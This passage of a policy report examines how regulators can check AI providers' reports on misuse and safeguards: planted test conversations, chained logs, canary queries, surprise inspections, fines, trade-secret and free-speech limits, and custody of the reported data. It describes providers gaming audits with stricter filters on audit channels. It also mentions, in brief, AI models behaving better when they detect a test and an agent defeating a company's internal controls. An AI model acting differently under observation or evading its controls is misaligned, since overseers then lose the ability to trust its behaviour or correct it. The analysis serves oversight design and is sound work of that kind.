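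The evidence supports that explanation. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis on the corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. The share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was, so it was unlikely to be an attempt to deceive researchers.

Officials could examine a series of corrections to see whether the original errors mostly favored the provider. If errors were equally likely to help or hurt the provider, ten independent errors would all help it only about once in 1,000 times. But an honest company may also check an embarrassing number more carefully than a flattering one, so the errors that remain will mostly favor it. A one-sided pattern is therefore a good reason to investigate but does not prove intent.

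Intent is harder to judge in the German case. Facebook said the law was unclear, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019), and a company could sincerely believe that it had to count only complaints made on the official form. With AI, a model may behave better when it detects a test even if nobody at the company intended that, and officials would see the same pattern as with Volkswagen.

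A regulator should be able to order a correction without proving intent, because that proof usually requires internal records. Without the documents that Reuters obtained, for example, Meta's clean-up in Japan would have looked like ordinary enforcement. The regulator should keep larger penalties for deliberate deception.

### When an audit cannot detect cheating

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor can't detect manipulated answers that meet the required standard if its only source is a special connection through which the company supplies them. The company can return exactly the answers that a compliant company would give, so asking more questions doesn't help.

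Suppose the law requires safeguards to block 90% of certain attacks. A provider blocks 70% for the public but 95% on the audit connection, where it uses a stricter filter. Officials could expose this by sending 200 of the same attacks through each route. They would see about 190 blocked on the audit connection and 140 through ordinary accounts, a gap seven times what chance would typically produce.

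The second source doesn't have to match the first perfectly. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated a company whose model for predicting income favored men, and which altered its answers to the auditor to hide the bias. The auditor matched the two sources by guessing people's gender from their first names, which was right 94.2% of the time. The auditor set aside 127 of its 750 queries for this comparison and detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

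However, the auditor has to measure independently how often the sources would disagree if the provider were honest. If officials accepted the provider's claim that ordinary accounts normally block 25 percentage points fewer attacks, the gap in the example would seem innocent.

Small failures are especially easy to hide. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers a test of whether a model accepts men and women at similar rates. If the test covers 200 men and 200 women, changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point. A company whose gap between the two rates is one percentage point over the limit can therefore pass by changing two of its 400 answers.

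The auditor can include some questions, called canaries, to which it already knows the company's real answer. If the company changes m of its n answers, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where k is the number of canaries and q is the chance that the company fails to recognize one. With two changed answers out of 400, 50 canaries and a q of 0.8, the chance is only 18%. If the company had to change 40 answers, it would be 98%.

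Godinot and colleagues therefore hide which answers the auditor will read, so that the company has to change more of them. The company answers a much larger set of questions and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of all its answers, so that it can't alter them later. The auditor then reads some of the answers using private information retrieval, which looks up database entries without revealing which ones. Each lookup in a one-gigabyte database takes about a tenth of a second. In experiments on three datasets, this method often roughly doubled the chance of detection, though detection remained very unlikely where one group was small.

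The technique could also stop a provider from learning, as Meta did in Japan, which of its records interest a regulator. But it hides only the choice of questions, so the provider still knows that the whole set belongs to an audit and could apply a stricter filter to all of it.

A company could also behave well during an audit and change its model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) includes this possibility in its theory. The natural defense is to test repeatedly through ordinary accounts. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that auditors also use what they already know about a task to judge whether a company's answers are plausible. This helps only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects.

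### Planted test conversations

Officials can check a classifier by planting conversations that it should flag. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding pre-recorded images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

British financial firms must check customers and payments against a list of sanctioned people and companies. Real matches are rare. Among firms with automated or repeat screening, 95% had found none among their customers since 2022, according to the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026). A report of zero matches is therefore almost no evidence of whether a firm's software works. According to UK Finance, the FCA gives firms artificial data to run through their systems. In these tests, 90% of alerts identified the right party when the name matched the list exactly, but only 75% did when the spelling varied slightly. Some systems missed people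 because a title lowered the match score or the name was too long.

Suppose officials plant 400 misuse conversations over a month to test an AI provider's claim that its classifier has 90% recall. If the claim is true, the classifier should flag about 360, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 6. If recall is really 80%, it will flag about 320, which is more than six standard deviations below 360, a gap that chance would almost never produce. But 400 cases are too few to detect a small difference reliably. With 88% recall, the classifier would flag about 352, a result that could easily occur with 90% recall.

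The test fails if the provider can recognize the planted cases. A provider with 80% recall that recognized half of the 400 cases and flagged all of those would detect 200 + 160 = 360, matching its claim. Greyball shows that account details can give officials away, so they would need ordinary accounts with different payment cards, locations and histories. They would also have to mix harmless conversations with the attacks, and should vary the wording. Portland's first rules for ride-hailing companies prohibited them from blocking officials, and a law on AI monitoring could similarly prohibit AI providers from singling out test accounts.

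Officials using test accounts can see whether the provider blocks an answer or closes an account, but they need the provider's records to find out whether the classifier flagged the conversation. They could leave a sealed list of the test accounts with an independent body and open it after the provider has reported its flags. The same body could stop a threat planted in a test from reaching the police.

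Even if a provider doesn't notice a test, the test measures recall only on the attacks officials thought of. Artificial cases may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones, so officials should use them to check a provider's claim, not to estimate the share of all misuse the provider catches.

### Comparing records from different sources

Comparison exposed both of Facebook's reporting failures. The German authority noticed that the report Facebook filed under the law conflicted with its report on enforcing its community standards. Comparing two documents from the same company can reveal an omission if different teams prepared them for different purposes.

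The records of hosts and application developers are a stronger check on an AI provider's totals, and public surveys can add another. If a country has 50 million adults and 30% of a random sample of 10,000 say they used the provider's chatbot in the past week, that implies about 15 million users, give or take half a million. If the provider reports 9 million, it may have left out a product, or people may have confused its chatbot with a competitor's, so officials would have to ask about the gap. Surveys are much less useful for measuring misuse, since few people will tell an interviewer that they asked a chatbot for help with a crime.

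Officials can also compare the answers a company gives them with those it gives elsewhere. *AgentProv* (2026) cites earlier research that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models because their output did not have the expected distribution. But honest services can fail such tests too, as *API-TAIL* showed, so the 11 flagged services did not necessarily cheat. *AgentProv* instead compares which tools a model chooses in set situations, since a service's added instructions affect these choices less. It detected when one model was substituted for another in all 630 pairs it tested. However, the method needs a trusted reference, which officials would have to get from the assessed model.

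### Logs that reveal later changes

A provider that learns of an inspection could edit its records first. Chained hashes make such edits detectable. Each entry in the log includes the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it:

hash of entry 2 = H(hash of entry 1, record 2)

Each log entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes its hash and every later one. The provider sends the latest hash to the regulator each hour. An inspector can later recalculate the chain and compare it with the hashes the regulator received. Without those outside copies, the provider could rewrite the whole chain undetected.

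The chain can store a fingerprint of each conversation, combined with a secret random number, while the text stays elsewhere. The provider can then delete a user's conversation on schedule without breaking the chain. The regulator receives only a string of characters that reveals nothing about any user. Time-stamped entries would also make it harder for a provider to misstate when it discovered an incident.

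A chained log can't show that a record was true when the provider wrote it, or that the provider recorded everything. Planted conversations help because officials know they took place. If the provider leaves a random 1% of conversations out of the log, officials who look for 300 planted ones have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it leaves out only a particular business customer's conversations, officials would have to plant some through that customer's product to detect the gap.

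### Surprise inspections and insiders

After the Greyball disclosures, Portland compared two kinds of inspection to look for signs that companies were still evading its officers. In the city, officers posed as customers and booked rides through the apps, so a company could have recognized them and sent its best drivers. At the airport, they walked up to drivers already waiting. Drivers failed at similar rates in both. The city found no evidence of evasion after April 2015 but cautioned that it was "inherently difficult to prove a negative".

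An AI inspector could similarly arrive without notice and compare the classifier version and threshold on the live servers with those the provider reported. If a provider weakened its safeguards on a random 10% of days, 12 surprise inspections a year would have a 72% chance of falling on at least one such day. The inspector would need to see the servers quickly, since an engineer can change a threshold in minutes. A chained log of configuration changes would reduce that risk.

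Employees can reveal things that an inspector wouldn't know to ask about. The *New York Times* learned about Greyball from current and former Uber employees, more than two years after the company used it in Portland. Whistleblowers can also explain why a company made a change, which comparing figures can't do. But they come forward unpredictably, they may know only part of what happened, and fewer will speak if they expect to lose their jobs. The whistleblower protections in some state laws therefore support every other way of checking reports.

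### How large a fine has to be

A company that cares only about money will misreport if it gains more than the fine it expects. The expected fine is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the fine. If regulators catch misreporting 5% of the time and the fine is the EU AI Act's 3% of turnover, the expected fine is

0.05 × 3% = 0.15% of turnover

For a provider with $20 billion in turnover, that would deter only gains below $30 million. If better checks raised the chance of detection to 50%, the same fine would deter gains of up to $300 million.

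Meta's documents suggest how large the gains can be. Staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%. A fine of 3% of revenue wouldn't outweigh a 4.8% loss, even if regulators caught every violation.

Taiwan created a stronger incentive by telling Meta it would owe $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines could exceed Meta's entire profit there. Meta complied, and Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads then fell by 96%, though it had also introduced its own detection software and a portal for public reports. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification led to a drop of up to 29%, but Meta's systems showed the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. An AI provider might likewise strengthen its safeguards only where officials test them, so regulators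 in different countries should share their results.

The simple calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and criminal charges. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil payments. Portland, by contrast, did not penalize Uber, partly because the company had stopped using Greyball and had cooperated with the investigation, according to Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017). Leniency may encourage companies to cooperate once caught, but it does little to deter evasion.

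Larger penalties also make companies focus on what the regulator measures. Singh and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A provider rewarded for a high number of bans could ban harmless users, and one rewarded for a low hit rate could raise the threshold for a hit. Officials should judge several measures together, change some of the tests without warning, and avoid a single pass mark that a company can reach by altering a few answers.

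### What survives an uncooperative provider

The most reliable evidence comes from sources the provider doesn't control. Officials can test the public service through ordinary accounts, as long as the provider doesn't recognize them. Organizations attacked by AI agents can report the attacks, and if another company hosts the model, its billing records can show the total number of requests. Surveys can show roughly how many people use a model. Whistleblowers may reveal deliberate deception, but regulators can't count on one coming forward.

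Hit rates, recall estimates and transcript samples are much weaker evidence if the provider chooses the data and nobody checks it. They become useful again if officials can plant cases, draw the sample from a chained log and inspect the servers without notice. A provider that refuses all of this can still hide most misuse in private conversations, because usually nobody else has a record of them. The regulator can then only penalize the refusal.

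Some internal incidents are even harder to discover. If an agent defeats a company's controls but never reaches an outside system, there is no victim to report it and no public service to test. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator has to rely on on-site inspectors and employees who are willing to talk.

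## Trade secrets and the security of reported data

Providers that resist inspection will often argue that their records are trade secrets. US federal law defines a trade secret as information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because others who could profit from it don't know it.

*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains why AI companies depend heavily on trade secret protection. Weights have no human author, so copyright probably doesn't cover them. Patents suit only inventions specific enough to describe in an application, but much progress in AI comes from know-how and better data. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its protection once the public learns it.

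The items that an interface could carry differ in who might exploit them and for how long:

| Item | Who could exploit it | How | When the risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request volumes by sector | Competitors | Find gaps in the market and approach customers there | Probably within a year or two |
| Classifier thresholds | Attackers | Word requests to score just below them | When the provider changes the classifier |
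| Report of an unrepaired flaw | Attackers | Use the flaw before engineers fix it | After the repair |
| Details of training data | Competitors, attackers | Copy the sources, or plant corrupted text in them | Slowly, if the provider keeps using the same sources |
| Weights | Competitors, foreign states | Run the product itself without paying, or without safeguards | When the model is obsolete |

A misuse rate is less sensitive. A high one would embarrass a provider, but a competitor could do little with it.

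### What US officials must keep secret

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information they learn at work, unless the law authorizes it. Violators face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. The Act generally doesn't cover state officials or contractors' staff, so an interface that relies on either would need its own secrecy rule.

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, if companies had been required to submit information, courts generally did not let agencies withhold it unless its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual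 stores received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

An agency that made such a promise might therefore be able to withhold even an embarrassing misuse rate. But under a 2016 amendment, it must also foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, and judges have disagreed about how much harm is enough. Congress could settle this for AI by writing a specific exemption, as it did for bank examination reports.

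### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed that such data would be kept secret, so publishing data submitted in those years, or using them to approve a competitor's product, could be a taking. After 1978 the law specified how the agency could use and disclose companies' data, and the Court held that companies could no longer expect more secrecy than the law provided.

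Musser knows of only one case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their products' ingredients, though the two judges in the majority disagreed about why.

Promising secrecy encourages candid reports and helps an agency refuse requests for records, but it also strengthens a company's claim to compensation if a later government publishes the data. A statute could avoid much of this problem by stating from the start what officials will publish and when. If the law said that sector volumes would become public after 18 months, for example, no company could reasonably expect to keep them secret for longer.

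This might not defeat every claim, because some scholars think the government can't make companies give up trade secrets in return for a license. Musser therefore recommends also giving companies a way to seek compensation, such as arbitration, which would make a court less likely to strike down the whole law.

### Free-speech challenges to compelled reports

Companies have had more success challenging reporting laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. They also had to count the posts they flagged and acted on in each category, much as an AI provider would count flagged conversations.

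X, formerly Twitter, sued over AB 587, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that X was likely to win. California described the required reports as a transparency measure about a product, which would have needed only a modest justification. But the court held that the reports made companies express opinions on disputed questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. California did not argue that AB 587 met this standard.

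In a February 2025 settlement, California accepted that these provisions were unconstitutional and agreed to pay X $345,576, according to Goldman (2025), in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*. Companies must still describe how their automated systems enforce their rules and when a person reviews the results. Goldman, a law professor who has filed briefs against similar laws, thinks this duty is also unconstitutional.

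Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, whether an AI reporting law survives could depend on the categories it requires companies to report. A company that counts requests for help with nerve agents expresses much less of a political opinion than one that counts "extremist" conversations. The court also raised, without endorsing, the possibility that a state might ask for a sample of removed posts without making the company explain its reasons. A regulator that read sampled conversations and classified them itself would be taking a similar approach.

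xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, is testing how far these limits apply to AI. It sued in December 2025 over California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish high-level summaries of their training data on 12 topics, including its sources and whether it contains personal information. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate. He also criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports, and found that it had not shown that the law threatened any actual trade secret.

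*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. The California law remains in force during the appeal. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show competitors which data to collect. California replies that the company has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

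The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed standard for laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products. If the court agreed, requirements to report most of the figures proposed for an interface would be fairly safe from challenge. A broad ruling for xAI would put many of those requirements in doubt, at least the ones that require publication.

A dispute over climate reporting could affect how an AI law should frame its questions. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked California's SB 261, which requires companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*, 2025). At a hearing in January 2026, judges explored the distinction between standardized factual data and narratives that require judgment, according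 to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). The hearing did not settle the matter, but it suggests that requiring a count with a fixed definition would be easier to defend than requiring a narrative about risk.

### European and Californian rules on AI secrets

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. They may request only strictly necessary data, which they must secure and delete once it is no longer needed. The Act extends this protection to documents from providers of general-purpose models. Members of the public can request documents from EU institutions, which can refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. The American exemption for commercial information has no public-interest override.

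California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the law doesn't require them to file that text with the state, so officials may know no more about a redacted passage than the public does.

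SB 53 also exempts incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use from California's public-records law. The state's emergency office can share incident reports with other agencies and the federal government, but must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security.

### Reporting without publishing

A company can give a regulator a trade secret without losing legal protection for it, as long as the regulator keeps it confidential. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, quotes the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which suggested letting regulators examine models "even when trade secrets or intellectual property laws protect them." *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes sending usage statistics and details of training only to governments, but sharing incidents and risk assessments with other developers and independent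 experts too.

Published totals can reveal a company's secrets when few companies contribute to them. Suppose hospitals send 100 million requests a month to three providers: 70 million to A, 28 million to B and 2 million to C. If the regulator publishes the total, B can subtract its own 28 million and learn that A has at most 72 million, which is within 3% of the true figure. Statistics offices routinely suppress or merge figures like this one. An AI regulator would often have to do the same, or delay publication until the figures were too old to help a competitor, because there are only about five leading developers.

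Under complete secrecy, nobody outside the regulator could tell whether it had ignored a warning or misread its data. Outsiders could find the faults in the EU's database of deleted posts only because it was public. Companies can also want openness. Whitford (2026) reports in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that technology companies as well as policy groups were worried about the government's secrecy over its role in model releases.

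A regulator could publish its methods, the number of reports it received and what it did about them, while keeping the reports confidential. An outside auditor with access to the files could check the published account.

### Who should hold the data

Each possible holder has a different weakness:

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One AI regulator | Can combine figures on use, misuse and incidents | One target for thieves and for political pressure |
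| Statistics office | Long experience with confidential business data | Usually can't use the data to enforce rules |
| Security agency | Secure systems and experts on weapons and hacking | Works in secret and may want to exploit what it learns |
| Accredited third party | Can hire specialists and serve several regulators | May depend on fees from the companies it checks |
| Provider, with query rights for officials | No second store to steal from | Can alter records or watch the queries |

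US law allows statistical agencies to use data collected under a pledge of confidentiality only for statistics. An employee who discloses such data faces up to five years in prison, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. Companies could therefore safely report usage by sector to a statistical agency, but the agency couldn't warn a regulator that one provider's misuse rate had tripled.

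It is probably best to divide the data among agencies. A statistics office could hold usage totals, and the AI regulator could hold incident reports, misuse counts and descriptions of safeguards. A security agency would receive only the details of weapons or hacking that need its expertise. Conversations and model weights would stay with the provider, where officials could examine them. *Responsible Reporting* also suggests sending different data to different bodies. The drawback of dividing the data is that each agency may miss what another knows, and Whitford describes an apparent lack of coordination between American civilian and intelligence agencies.

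### Independence from the government of the day

*Responsible Reporting* lists four things a government recipient needs: secure systems, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. CAISI, the obvious American candidate, now looks weak on at least two.

In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that the move could bring CAISSI more prominence and money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

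A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to work at the White House. Citing The Information, Reuters said they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

Neither account shows that anyone changed a finding, and *Responsible Reporting* itself named Kratsios's office as a possible recipient of safety data in 2024. CAISSI's leadership turnover is stronger evidence that it lacks independence. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August. A company that reported a serious flaw to CAISSI today could not be sure who would read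 the report, and the public might never learn what the center concluded.

Congress could give the center's director a fixed term, although the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal. Congress could also require CAISSI to publish its findings on set dates and send them to congressional committees at the same time. This would make it harder for officials to withhold a finding, though they could still soften it.

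### A break-in at the SEC

Hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, in 2016. Companies could submit test filings before the real ones, and some of the tests contained genuine earnings results that the companies had not yet announced.

According to US prosecutors, hackers stole a company's test filing from the SEC one afternoon in May 2016, six minutes after it arrived. The company announced its results half an hour after the filing. Before the announcement, an accomplice bought about $2.4 million of its shares, which he later sold for a profit of more than $270,000. The SEC alleged that the group traded ahead of at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but did not tell the public until September 2017.

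The SEC didn't need real earnings to test its system, and the hackers would have had much less to steal if it had rejected test filings that contained them. An AI regulator should likewise require companies to test new forms with invented data. The stolen earnings were valuable for only a few hours, but a classifier threshold could help attackers for months. Leaving data with companies is also risky, as Salt Typhoon's intrusions into American phone networks showed.

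### Safeguards and what they leave open

A purpose limit would let officials use the data only for AI safety. Tax and immigration officials could not search the data, and neither could government buyers, who might otherwise use one provider's figures to negotiate with another.

To enforce that limit, the regulator should log every time an official opens a file and have an outside auditor check the log, as with released transcripts. Officials will still remember what they read, so those who have read several companies' secrets should have to wait before they join a competitor.

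Deleting reported data on set dates reduces the damage from a theft. If a provider files monthly, a thief could take 120 returns from a regulator that keeps them for ten years, but only 24 from one that deletes them after two. The statute would have to set the dates, since US agencies generally can't destroy records without an approved schedule. It should also exempt evidence in a pending investigation.

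Delayed publication would address most commercial objections. The regulator could publish sector volumes after 18 months, and details of a flaw once the provider had fixed it. It should not automatically publish an old threshold, because the provider might use a similar one in its next classifier.

These measures don't resolve the free-speech question, which is before the Ninth Circuit. They also work only if the government obeys them, and a later legislature could repeal a purpose limit while the regulator still held years of data collected under it. Companies and users would then be protected only to the extent that the regulator had collected little data or had already deleted it.
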